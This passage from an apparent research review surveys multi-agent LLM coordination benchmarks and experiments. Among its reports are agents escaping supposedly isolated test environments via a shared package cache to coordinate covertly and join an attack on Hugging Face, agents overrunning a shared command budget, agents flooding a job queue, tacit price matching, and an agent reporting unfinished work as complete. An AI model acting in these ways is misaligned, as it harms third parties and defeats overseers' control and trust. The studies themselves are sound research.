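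People can disagree about a short exchange even when they have all the facts. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' security scenarios, a lead agent told to cover up an attack isolated the wrong computer. An analyst agent noticed, named the right computer and asked the lead to isolate it, but the lead refused. The analyst then filed a report that described the conflict but listed the wrong computer as the isolated host. Shekkizhar and colleagues count this as detecting a contradiction without acting on it. Another reader might say that the analyst had objected, had no authority to do more, and had correctly recorded which computer the lead said it had isolated.

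## Coding agents that were told their partner's plan

Two benchmarks from 2026 test more directly whether agents use what they tell each other. Both have many pairs of agents change the same program at the same time under different conditions, for example with and without a way to send messages, and count how often the pairs succeed at the same work.

### Two features for one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents 652 tasks from 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same version of a library, and each has to add one feature but can read only that feature's description. The features are small, with reference solutions that change 52 lines on average. They are compatible, since the researchers wrote code that contains them all and passes every test. But the two reference solutions conflict in 77% of the tasks, so agents that ignore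 each other's work are likely to make conflicting changes.

The agents work on separate copies of the library and cannot see each other's files. Either can send a message at any time, and the harness inserts it into the partner's next prompt. The harness therefore performs the first two of the five steps in the backup example, which are making the text available and opening it. When both agents have finished, a program merges their changes. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. For comparison, Khatua and colleagues also gave both features to a single agent.

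| Model | One agent builds both features | Two agents build one each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

Working in pairs, agents using the two strongest models succeeded on roughly a quarter of the tasks, a little over half as often as one agent working alone. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that easy tasks leave agents with spare effort for coordinating.

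On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each added agent brings another feature that has to work, some of this fall would happen even without coordination problems. A rough calculation, which is not from *CooperBench*, shows how much. Let *s* be the success rate with two agents. If each feature fails independently, *n* agents succeed with probability $s^{n/2}$. If failures come instead from clashes between pairs of agents, and each pair clashes independently, the probability is $s^{n(n-1)/2}$, because *n* agents form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. With *s* at 68.6%, the first formula gives 57% for three agents and 47% for four, and the second gives 32% and 10%. The measured rates lie between the two, so adding agents apparently caused more trouble than the extra features alone would, though the trouble grew more slowly than the number of pairs.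 The test was small, and its tasks were probably easier than most, given the 68.6% success rate with two agents.

### What the messages changed

Khatua and colleagues repeated the main test without the message channel, and success rates hardly changed. Pairs of GPT-5 agents succeeded on 27.9% of tasks with or without messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs succeeded on 25.9% with messages and 27.3% without. Yet some agents used up to a fifth of their steps to communicate, and for most models the messages significantly reduced merge conflicts. These occur when both agents change the same part of a file and Git cannot combine the changes automatically.

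The way the benchmark merges code explains part of this. It first tries an ordinary Git merge. If the result doesn't pass the tests, it tries keeping both agents' lines, and then uses a small model trained to resolve trivial conflicts. With the ordinary merge alone, GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without, and Claude pairs on 16.7% and 12.3%. The later steps fixed more of the runs without messages, which erased the difference. So messages helped agents avoid conflicts that a better merging tool could also repair, but did little about the other failures, which were the majority.

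### Acting as if the partner had said nothing

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand and assigned each to one of three causes. In 42%, one agent had clearly said what it was doing and the other acted as if the first were not doing it, which they call a failure of expectation. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. In the remaining 26%, communication broke down, for example because an agent never answered a direct question.

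Their example of a failed expectation comes from two agents working on a file called prompts.py:

1. Agent A announces that it will change the file and call `get_global_filters()`, a function that agent B is going to write.
2. Agent B states that it will insert `GLOBAL_FILTERS` at a specific place in the file.
3. Agent A goes on working as if B's code will not exist.
4. The merge fails.

The conversation contained all the information agent A needed. A had named B's function in its own message, so it had taken in enough of B's plan to refer to it. A failed at the fourth step because it did not connect B's plan to the code it was writing.

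A's workspace may have made the plan harder to follow, because B's function did not exist there and code that called it would have failed whenever A tried to run it. An agent that tests its work as it goes gets constant evidence about the files in its workspace, but its only evidence about the files after the merge is a message further back in its context. This is a guess about why A ignored the plan, and *CooperBench* does not test it.

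Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article about the study, describes a more striking case. Two agents were adding text patterns to the same section of a file. Agent A warned that their changes would conflict in the merge if B also added the section header and A's pattern. B replied that it would add the complete section, including A's pattern. B's version of that pattern survived the merge, but it lacked the curly braces A had mentioned, and the tests failed.

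Stanford HAI points out that a human colleague would be unlikely to overwrite someone's work after such a warning, if only for social reasons. A more charitable reading is that B copied A's part to avoid the conflict A had warned about, since Git can merge two identical additions without a conflict. But B could not see A's code and had to reproduce the pattern from a description. On this reading, B made a copying mistake that seeing A's file would have prevented.

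The 42% figure is less certain than the examples. It represents 21 of the 50 runs, compared with 16 for broken promises, and with a sample this small the true share could easily be anywhere from 29% to 56%. The readers also knew that every run had failed, which was also a problem for the taxonomies of agent logs. Failed expectations are clearly common in these runs, but 50 runs are too few to establish that they are the most common cause.

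### Where to edit and what to build

Khatua and colleagues explain the weak effect of messages by distinguishing agreement on who edits which lines from agreement on what the code should do. The first prevents merge conflicts, but agents need both to pass the tests.

One example uses Jinja, a library for filling in text templates. Its `groupby` function sorts items into groups, such as users by city. One agent had to add an option that decides whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same value, and the other had to add an option that reverses the order of the groups. Both options belong in the same few lines of code. The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers and who would edit first. To avoid a conflict, the second agent wrote both options into its own copy. It then reported that the first option was on by default, when it should have been off.

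Khatua and colleagues' account of the failure suggests that the first agent stated the correct default value and the reason for it, which was to match an existing function, and that the second agent then reported the opposite. If so, both agents could see the contradiction, and neither remarked on it. Khatua and colleagues conclude that the agents never discussed the default and that one clear sentence about it would have prevented the failure, but another sentence might also have been ignored.

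Conflicts were less frequent when agents agreed early on where each would edit. When the first turn contained a plan, 29.4% of runs had a merge conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Runs without conflicts also mentioned line numbers more often, 32.6 times on average against 22.5, and had a higher ratio of plans to questions. Khatua and colleagues interpret the questions as a symptom of existing trouble. These are correlations, and agents that plan immediately may simply be the ones that understood their task. But task difficulty alone doesn't explain the link between early plans and fewer conflicts, which was significant at seven of eight difficulty levels.

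The prompt may partly explain how much the agents talked about where in the code they were working. It included instructions to prevent merge conflicts, give exact file paths and line numbers, and divide files into sections that don't overlap. It also included an instruction to share their approach, but none to compare default values or agree on how the finished features should behave. Khatua and colleagues had revised the prompt to correct failures they saw with earlier versions, but they report that such revisions brought only marginal gains.

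### Claims that a partner cannot check

Khatua and colleagues suggest that an agent may disregard a plan it has read because developers train models to ask for evidence and to resist claims they can't verify. This training is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead the model, but an agent also can't verify what its partner reports about the partner's copy of the code. If agent A says that it has added a function at line 50, agent B can check line 50 in its own copy and find nothing there.

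The hypothesis is plausible but untested, and it doesn't fit the second most common cause. In one of those runs, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported the work as complete. Its partner trusted it too much and relied on code that was missing after the merge. Training agents to believe one another would probably reduce failed expectations but make broken promises more damaging.

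Agents can reduce both by making claims that their partner can check without seeing the other copy, which Khatua and colleagues call checkable commitments. An agent might paste the exact signature of a function (the line giving its name, inputs and defaults) or say exactly where it will insert code. In some successful runs, agents did something similar without special instructions. They divided roles and both confirmed the division, assigned blocks of lines, or offered the partner a choice between two fully specified plans. By Clark and Schaefer's standard, this is stronger evidence of understanding than an acknowledgement.

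A checkable claim helps only if somebody checks it. In the Jinja case, the second agent's status message included the signature with the wrong default, and the first agent did not object. Software could do the checking instead. *Claim Plane* (2026) describes a system where coding agents declare the changes they intend to make and the system enforces those declarations. A larger test of the design, on 30 pairs of CooperBench features, was planned but had not yet been run.

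Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, tested whether enforcing team rules helps agents more than only showing them the rules. Their agents turn recurring problems into rules, such as one that requires a reviewer to compare any change to a shared interface with the written specification. The researchers then gave such rules to new agents working on new software. Without the rules, the new agents' programs passed 25.4% of test cases. This rose to 34.6% when the agents could read the rules, and to 41.2% when the harness also enforced them by changing the order of actions and blocking work that lacked the required evidence. The margin of error on the last gain is wide, from 0.7 to 15.6 percentage points. Still, some of a rule's benefit seems to depend on the harness enforcing it rather than leaving the agent to remember it.

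### Two developers with separate requests

The agents in CooperBench knew they were teammates. ParallACT, the benchmark behind the hand-off figures from Mediratta and colleagues, simulates two developers who each send an agent to work on the same code without planning together. Each of its 155 pairs of requests consists of one from an existing benchmark and a new one, written by the researchers or by GPT-5.6 Sol, that affects the same code.

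In the 70 complementary pairs, neither request is much use without the other. In one pair, the agents work on Vuls, a program that looks for known security flaws. The first agent has to make Vuls recognise a brand of network switch, and the second has to make it choose the right software names for the hardware it recognises. The two halves work only if they use the same name for the switch.

In each of the 85 contradictory pairs, one solution can satisfy both requests, so the pairs are not strictly contradictory. But both requests change the same code, and mechanically combining two separate solutions fails. In one pair from Ansible, a tool for managing computers, one request is for stricter rules on variable names and the other is for an option to accept names with dots. The joint solution splits a dotted name at the dots and applies the stricter rules to each part, which an agent with only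 one of the requests has no reason to do.

Mediratta and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs under many arrangements. The cost column shows price-weighted token use relative to that of a single agent on the same contradictory pairs.

| Arrangement | Contradictory pairs solved | Complementary pairs solved | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.0 |
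| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.2 |
| Two agents, alternating for four turns | 50% | 80% | 1.9 |
| In parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.2 |
| In parallel, told that another agent is at work | 26% | 60% | 1.1 |
| In parallel, messages through a shared file | 20% | 63% | 1.4 |
| In parallel, shared file with set points for exchanging plans | 22% | 71% | 1.6 |
| In parallel, inboxes with set points for exchanging plans | 32% | 77% | 2.2 |
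| In parallel, messages and the partner's request | 56% | 83% | 2.7 |

When agents were unaware of each other, 68% of the first agents and 92% of the second wrote code that passed their own tests on the contradictory pairs, but the combined code passed both sets of tests only 16% of the time. Letting each agent run its own tests while it worked raised the individual rates to 98%, but joint success only to 38%.

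Knowing that another agent existed made no reliable difference. The rise from 16% to 26% could be due to chance, and six further combinations of model and harness averaged 19% both with and without this knowledge. Still, this knowledge can be enough in a particular case, as with the Vuls pair, which failed when the agents were unaware of each other and succeeded once each knew that somebody was working on a related request.

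Messages helped a little more. For Opus 4.8 on contradictory pairs, only the messaging arrangement with inboxes and set points for exchanging plans clearly beat no contact, and it used about twice as many tokens as a single agent. The six other combinations, all with open-weight models, averaged between 23% and 28% with messages, compared with 19% without contact.

### Messages that arrived too late, and agreements that did not help

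Agents in ParallACT had to run a command to read their messages, whereas CooperBench's harness delivered them automatically. ParallACT's agents usually sent a message before they began editing, but they checked for replies mainly at the start and end of their work. They never opened about a third of messages. Only 21% to 23% were read before the recipient's first edit, and more than a quarter arrived after the recipient had finished. Much of the failure therefore occurred at the second step, before an agent could take the message into account. Automatic delivery would fix this problem, but CooperBench's results suggest that it would not be enough.

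Opus 4.8 agents discussed the code that both needed to change in 88% of conversations about contradictory pairs. In 59%, they reached a specific agreement on names, data or who would edit what. But 61% of the contradictory runs with such an agreement still ended in a merge conflict, and only 19% passed. A model labelled the conversations without knowing the outcomes, and its labels matched a human reader's on 90% of a small sample.

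Some of these agents agreed on a correct design, and then each wrote it into the same function. Small differences in variable names, quotation marks or line order were enough to cause a conflict. In other runs, each agent left the merging to the other, or both avoided the disputed code. Mediratta and colleagues note that the agents often tried to keep their agreements but failed.

CooperBench's agents, by contrast, agreed on where to make their edits but neglected what the edits would contain. The prompts could explain this difference. CooperBench's prompt asked for line numbers and warned about merge conflicts, while ParallACT's messaging prompts asked agents to share intentions, interfaces and assumptions, and did not mention that anyone would merge the code. Agents may tend to settle whichever of the two matters they are asked about. The studies also used different models and tasks, so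 establishing this would require testing both prompts on the same pairs.

### Giving each agent the partner's request

The last row of the table comes closest to testing whether shared information is enough. Each agent had the message channel and the partner's request word for word, but still could not see the partner's code. Opus 4.8 solved 56% of the contradictory pairs and 83% of the complementary ones, which is not detectably worse than a single agent with both requests. The open-weight models also improved, from 19% to 48% on contradictory pairs, but this was still clearly below their single-agent rate of 60%. On complementary pairs they solved 71%, compared with 72% for a single agent.

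This looks like good evidence that the agents had mainly lacked information. Each agent could have supplied that information in the other messaging conditions by pasting its request into its first message. A partner that has the request can work out a joint solution without having to infer what the request allows from the planned interface alone.

Besides giving each agent its partner's request, the prompt in this condition explained that someone would merge the two sets of changes and that both requests had to hold afterwards. It also asked the agents to solve the requests jointly and let them wait up to 90 seconds for a message. Any of these changes could have helped. An agent that knows about the merge has a reason to decide who edits the shared code, and one that can wait is less likely to start before reading the reply. A cleaner test would add only the partner's request to one of the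 ordinary messaging prompts and, in a separate condition, add only the explanation of the merge.

The agents' use of the extra information supports the idea that deciding who edits was important. In 85% of conversations about contradictory pairs, the agents assigned the disputed code to one of them, and merge conflicts fell from about two thirds of runs to less than a fifth. Runs with an assigned owner passed 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. In 15% of conversations, one agent built everything and the other withdrew, which is the strictest form of Cognition's single-writer rule. Some of the recovery therefore came from going back to one agent.

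Opus 4.8 solved the Ansible pair whenever one agent had both requests or the two agents took turns, but never when they worked in parallel, even if each had the other's request.

### Whether the agents needed to see each other's code

Another possible explanation for the results of both studies is that the agents couldn't see what their partner was writing. A message about code is a poor substitute for the code itself, as the copied pattern with the missing braces illustrates.

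Turn-taking in ParallACT gives some idea of how much seeing the partner's code matters. The second agent starts from the first agent's finished files without reading the first agent's request. Opus 4.8 solved 54% of contradictory pairs this way, almost the same as the 56% it solved when agents had the partner's request but not the code. Either kind of information seems to substitute for most of the other. The open-weight models did better with the finished code (60%) than with the request (48%). But taking turns also removes the merge and the timing problem, so these figures probably overstate the benefit of seeing the code.

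Giving agents more information did not always help. In some runs, the next agent could also read the history of who had changed what. Agents then removed at least half of their predecessor's new lines in 30% of hand-offs, compared with 15% without the history. With the history, the open-weight models' success on contradictory pairs also fell from 60% to 53%. The history was accurate, but the transcripts suggest that agents mistook the other agent's edits for a failed attempt at their own request. When the same lines appeared without an author, agents sometimes treated them as existing behaviour and built on them.

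Human pairs test more directly whether isolation explains the failures. The January version of *CooperBench* assumed, without testing it, that people would do better. In the conference version from October, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same coordination constraints, while agents solved three out of ten, so it is evidently possible to succeed under those constraints. The difficulty of the features alone doesn't explain the agents' failures either, because the best models still failed about half the time on tasks where each agent could build its own feature. The same version lists trouble using version control to coordinate as a separate kind of failure, so giving agents a way to exchange code doesn't guarantee that they will use it well.

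The comparison doesn't show what the developers did differently. *TeamBench* (2026) includes a study of 40 sessions in which people worked under the same division of roles as agents. The human teams put more effort into coordinating information that one role or another lacked. The tasks were different, but the observation fits the failure in ParallACT, where agents sent a plan and began editing before reading the reply.

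### Newer scores on CooperBench

Agents have improved on the benchmark since January. Du and colleagues compared published results after excluding 183 of the 652 tasks as broken. On the remaining 469, the best published pair of equal agents, which could also use Git, succeeded 59.1% of the time. A team with a lead agent reached 74.4%, and a pair using Relic's enforced rules reached 79.1%. These scores can't be compared directly with the January ones because of the excluded tasks, and because a stronger model would raise a pair's score even if the pair coordinated no better.

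In a smaller comparison that used Claude Opus 4.6 throughout, a single agent succeeded on 26 of 47 tasks, an ordinary pair on 13, and a pair using Relic on 28. As in January, the ordinary pair succeeded on half as many tasks as the single agent. Relic closed the gap, but its harness also helps choose each agent's next action and checks the work before accepting it, so the result doesn't show that the agents themselves got better at acting on what a partner told them.

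## Identical agents and resources that all of them can see

Agents can also interfere with each other when they all read a record the same way. Suppose thirty copies of one model open a task board at the same moment and all judge the same task most urgent. They have not diverged by Liu and colleagues' definition, because every agent would give the same answer about what to do next. All thirty start that task, and none works on the others. The release team would have had the same problem on a small scale without the build server's message.

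### One branch name for eighteen agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several cases in which agents made the same choices. In an early version of a game-building experiment, 30 agents based on the same model came online at the same time, and 18 of them created a Git branch, a named line of work in the repository, called "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop with no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents in another swarm were told to work together while each built something impressive, and more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws scenes by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. They could message one another, but agents with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

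Anthropic attributes this to the agents having the same model and similar contexts. Random sampling often adds too little variety to make them act differently, even when there are very many possible actions. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models. It also expects people to vary more than agents, but gives no figures for people in the same experiments.

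Identical agents can also crowd a shared resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth, without any other means of coordinating. The agents soon wrote background programs that polled the system 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Frequent polling may well help a single agent whose rivals poll rarely, but it stops helping once all of them do it. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system would have accepted from agents that waited, so there is no baseline for the 117.

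### How often copies collide

If two agents each pick one of ten tasks at random, they pick the same one 10% of the time. More generally, if each agent picks task *i* with probability $p_i$, independently of the other, they collide with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$. Now suppose that both have the same favourite, which each picks with probability 0.6, and that each spreads the remaining 0.4 evenly over the other nine tasks. The probability of a collision rises to about 38%:

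$$0.6^2 + 9\left(\frac{0.4}{9}\right)^2 \approx 0.360 + 0.018 = 0.378$$

Nearly all of this comes from the favourite. The value of 0.6 is realistic for at least one case, in which 18 of 30 agents (60%) chose "mvp-game-loop". Those 30 agents form 435 possible pairs, and in 153 of them (35%) both agents had chosen it.

In a larger team, the cost shows up as tasks that nobody starts. The expected number of different tasks that *n* agents start is

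$$\sum_i \left(1 - (1 - p_i)^n\right)$$

If ten agents each pick one of ten tasks at random, with equal probability, they start 6.5 different tasks on average and leave about a third untouched. With the shared favourite, they start 4.3 on average, and an average of six agents work on the favourite.

Trying again after a collision helps only if the agents' next choices differ. If two agents chose independently each time at the rates above, they would collide three times in a row about 5% of the time. But two agents that always respond to the same input in the same way will keep colliding. Both claim the task, see that another agent has claimed it, and withdraw. Both then see that the task is free and claim it again.

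### Something that differs

Identical agents therefore need to receive something different from each other, and they need a rule for using that difference. The simplest difference is a number. If the harness numbers the agents and has agent 7 take task 7, two agents never take the same task, and they don't need to exchange any messages. Adding the number to each branch name would have kept the 18 branches separate. But because the assignment is fixed, no other agent does task 7 if agent 7 crashes.

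A lock makes identical agents differ when they need to. They may all send the same request, but the system grants the first to arrive and refuses the rest, so the agent holding the lock then has different information from the others. This works even if nobody knows in advance how many agents there will be. But an agent that stops while holding a lock can block the task, so locks usually need a time limit.

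The remaining option is for a person or a lead agent to make the assignments, because they can consider what each agent has already read. Whoever does this must see the whole list and keep up with changes to it.

An agent can claim task 3 by posting a note on the board, but this is weaker than a lock because two agents can post the same claim before either has read the other's. The earlier calculation for the Flappy Bird subagents assumed that the two chose at random moments. Copies that start together from the same input are likely to make the same choice at about the same time, so even a short delay before each reads the other's note can let both claim the same task.

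Identical agents don't always stay alike, though. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own machine, and they all shared a forum. Using Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, while separate agents that each searched a set part of the code found 21 with 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the core code that the separate agents were assigned to search. Within the core code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

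The agents in the swarm built their own tools and came to specialise in different kinds of flaw, so agents with a forum and enough time can divide up work without being assigned roles. In this job, though, an agent could miss a flaw without undermining the others' work.

### Swarms that build one program

Agents depend on one another much more when they write a single program together. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours. Each agent had its own machine, and they all shared a forum and a code repository. Agents contributed by opening pull requests, which are proposed changes that become part of the program once somebody merges them.

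Anthropic tracked how many pull requests were merged by the end, and how much the agents' files overlapped. Let $w_f$ be the share of file *f* that an agent wrote. The agent's code sharing is the average share that others wrote, with more weight on files where the agent did more of the writing:

$$s = \frac{\sum_f w_f\,(1 - w_f)}{\sum_f w_f}$$

An agent scores 0 if it works only on files nobody else touches, and about 0.17 if it writes all of one file and half of another.

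| Model | Pull requests | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Merged share fell steeply as swarms grew; with 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 and closed few | Agents changed the same files, and their changes often conflicted |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most merged | The median agent wrote nearly all of each of its files |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Most merged | Relatively high |

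The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflict by hardly working together. In effect, they divided the program by file, which gave each agent something the others didn't have. A high merge rate is weak evidence of coordination in that case, because agents that never touch the same file can merge all their changes and still write parts that don't fit together, as happened with the Lua interpreter. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 had agents that worked on the same files and still merged most of their changes.

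Neither measure shows whether the parts worked together as a game. According to Anthropic, all the games were bad, with incomprehensible interfaces, and ran at a speed unsuited to human players. Changing the prompt made little difference, whether it only told the agents to form teams, specified the teams, or made one agent chief executive.

### A spending limit that nobody enforced

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, tested a team of agents that shared a limit of 20 command runs. The task came from TeamBench, where a planner, an executor and a verifier have different permissions. All three were instances of GPT-6 Sol.

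| Arrangement | Runs that exceeded the limit | Commands used |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 |
| Team shown the live count | 4 of 5 | Median of 29 |
| Harness refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 | Exactly 20 |
| Harness gives the executor 14 and the verifier 6 | 0 of 5 | No more than 20 |

The live count lowered the median from 70 to 29 commands, but it seldom kept the agents within the limit. Bad timing can explain only a little of the excess. If all three agents read that the team had used 19 commands and each then ran one more, the total would reach only 22. At a median of 29, agents must have continued after the count they could see had passed 20.

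Enforcing the limit didn't reduce the work done. The average score for partial progress was 0.874 with refusals and 0.860 for ordinary teams. It was 0.960 with fixed quotas, but those runs also had no sign-off requirement, so Heng doesn't treat the difference as an effect of the quotas. With only five runs per arrangement, the difference between five violations and four could easily be chance. The drop from four to none is unlikely to be chance, but it comes from one model on one task.

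A guard also has to count what the grader counts. In Heng's first attempt, the guard made no difference across 27 runs on three tasks because it counted entries in an internal ledger, while the grader counted shell commands. Teams ran between 22 and 67 commands against a limit of 20.

### Missing information and unassigned information

Heng also proves a theorem about when a team can be sure of acting correctly. Let *x* be a possible state of the world, $C(x)$ the set of actions that are valid in it, and $\Omega(x)$ what the team observes. A policy is a rule that selects an action from the observation alone. A policy that always selects a valid action exists if and only if, for every possible observation *y*,

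$$\bigcap_{x:\,\Omega(x) = y} C(x) \neq \emptyset$$

In words, all the states that look the same to the team must share at least one valid action. A policy gives one action per observation, so that action has to be valid in every state that produces the observation. Conversely, if the states behind each observation share a valid action, a policy can select it.

Guessing helps only so much when the condition fails. Suppose that *k* states look the same and no two of them share a valid action. The team behaves in the same way, with the same probabilities, in all of them. Let $q_i$ be the probability that it selects an action that is valid in state *i*. No action counts towards more than one state, so these probabilities add up to at most 1, and

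$$\min_i q_i \le \frac{1}{k}$$

A team can therefore guarantee a success rate of at most 1/*k*, which it reaches by listing one valid action for each state and picking from the list with equal probability. Messages between the agents don't raise this limit, because they contain only what the team as a whole had already observed.

Heng illustrated the theorem with a log of 60 events in which three teams changed one setting. GPT-6 Sol had to name the current version. With the whole log visible, it was right on 40 of 40 tasks. Hiding the last event left three possible versions (*k* = 3), and the model was right on 12 to 17 of 40. Longer reasoning, a separate verifier and a majority vote among five samples did not raise its accuracy significantly above one third. Adding one sentence that stated the current version restored its score to 40 of 40. In a repeat with other models, Claude Haiku 5.5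 named the version from before the hidden event in 76 of 80 tasks. This was always wrong because the hidden event had always changed the setting, so a vote among copies would hardly have helped.

In the budget task, by contrast, the team that saw the live count had the information it needed. The agents could tell a count of 19 from a count of 20, and at 20 they could still stay within the limit by running no more commands. The theorem's condition is met, so a policy that stays within the limit exists, but the agents didn't follow it. Adding the hidden event to the log supplied missing information, whereas in the budget task somebody, or some part of the harness, had to be responsible for acting on information that was already there.

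Heng separately shows that if each agent *i* checks only that its own spending $s_i$ is within the budget *B*, every check can pass while $\sum_i s_i > B$. With a budget of 10, for example, two agents can each approve spending 6. This describes the ordinary team, in which nobody saw the total. It explains less about the team with the live count, because agents that took turns and respected the count would have stayed within the limit. Four of five such teams overspent, but that result reflects how GPT-6 Sol behaved, and a more careful model might do better. A harness that refuses the 21st command enforces the limit however careful the model is.

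A visible number can also be out of date by the time an agent acts on it. In another of Heng's tests, an assistant for a phone company read a figure that changed before the assistant used it. In all ten runs, the assistant acted on the old figure and ordinary policy checks allowed it. A harness prevented all such actions by recording which version the assistant had read and blocking the action if the version had changed.

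### One agent per user

Agents that work for different people share resources too. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single agent that served everyone. They used 77 scenarios in four environments and up to five models. In the first three environments, the two Claude models did as follows when the separate agents could exchange messages:

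| Shared resource | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget for researchers' jobs | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Test machines before a software release | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Appointments at a full clinic | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

The figures for the token budget and the test machines are shares of the best achievable value. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without leaving the displaced patient unbooked. The fourth environment covered group orders and bookings in which one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honoured that request about twice as often as a team did.

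These gaps reflect differences in information and goals as well as misunderstanding. The single agent had every user's request in its context, whereas each separate agent started with only its own user's request and had no instruction to pursue a common goal. An agent that spent the token budget on its own user's jobs may have been doing what its user wanted.

Too few agents acted in the larger teams sharing the token budget, the opposite of the problem in the job queue. As teams grew from four users to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%, and the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents fell from 82% to 25%. Paliskara and colleagues think no agent took responsibility for ranking the jobs. They added a lead agent with no jobs of its own, and every version of it improved the team's results. When they told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight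 users did better than the single agent.

In the release scenarios, the agents needed no lead once they shared an order of priority. Without a shared order, their merges followed the order of value for only 19% to 49% of pairs. When Paliskara and colleagues told Opus 5 agents the release manager's order, the team did about as well as the best team with a lead, which reached 97% of the best achievable value. An order of priority works like numbering the agents, because they all read the same list but each has a different place on it and so a different next step.

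In the clinic, much of the trouble came from agents not using information they had. Some scenarios spread the facts about a patient's urgency over several phone calls. Among the patients Opus 5's team failed to book in time, one agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of cases, and the agent handling the patient had them at its last action in 57%. Sonnet 5's team more often lacked the facts, and one agent had them all in its context for only 47% of the patients the team missed. Messaging didn't reliably help. Opus 5 teams that could not message one another did better than teams that could, 81.0% against 69.5% on comparable runs, perhaps because all the agents could still read the shared patient notes. Opus 5's messaging team reached 95.3% when instructed to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call.

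The group orders failed mostly at the second step of the backup example, before the text was in the agent's context. In 94% to 99% of completed team runs, depending on the model, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But the request was in that agent's context when it ordered in only 47% to 67% of runs. When it was there, the order met the request 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% when it wasn't.

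Paliskara and colleagues then repeated runs that had failed, but changed the ordering system to block an agent's order until that agent had read all its messages. Repeating a failed run without the change is a fair comparison, since many failures disappear by chance when a run is repeated.

| Change | Failed Opus 5 runs that now honoured the request | Failed Sonnet 5 runs that now honoured the request |
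|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent may place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

The block improved results by 28 percentage points for Opus 5 and 32 for Sonnet 5. Putting a lead in charge of the order produced no detectable improvement, although a lead had helped with the token budget. This is probably because a lead who places the order before reading the messages still hasn't seen the request. Even with the block, more than a quarter of the repeated runs failed.

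### Coordination that nobody asked for

The scratch-store experiment in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* is evidence against the simple conclusion that agents need explicit coordination. Two of the four agents each received half of a calculation. One had a number whose digits added up to 34, the other had a number whose digits added up to 39, and the answer was the product of the two sums. Neither could finish without the other's half, and nobody had told them that they shared a store.

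With GPT-6 Astra and a shared store, both agents got the answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher independently rebuilt the experiment. When each agent had a private store and the same instructions, they never did. The agents wrote down their halves just as often in a private store as in a shared one, so they were probably keeping notes for themselves rather than writing for a reader.

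This success depended on one sentence in the prompt, which told the agents to check their workspace again before submitting. Every agent looked in the store at the start, before any had written to it, and found nothing. With the sentence, nearly all looked again and found the missing half. Without it, no GPT-6 Astra agent listed the store's contents again after its partner had written, most never wrote down their own half, and an agent read another's entry in only 1 of 50 runs.

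Other models did much worse under the original prompt. Claude Sonnet 5 agents read each other's entries in 2 of 50 runs, and two Gemini models never did, mainly because these agents seldom wrote anything down. When the researchers put the missing halves in the store beforehand, all four models they tested found and used them in nearly every run. Sonnet 5 had shared code better than the other models in Anthropic's swarms, so a model can be good at one kind of coordination and poor at another.

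Agents have also done this outside designed experiments. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* describes an incident in July 2026 in which agents in supposedly isolated OpenAI test environments used a shared package cache as a message board. Investigators counted about 1,200 agents on it within a week, about 700 of which took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face. In one of Anthropic's pricing games, agents that could not message one another matched prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

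Similarity helps in these cases because the agents gain from doing the same thing. Any number of agents can read a stored value without using it up, and sellers who charge the same price don't have to undercut each other. In the calculation, each agent also had a different half, and the two results came with distinct names. Most of the agents used these names as labels in the store, so an agent that needed its partner's half could guess what to look for.

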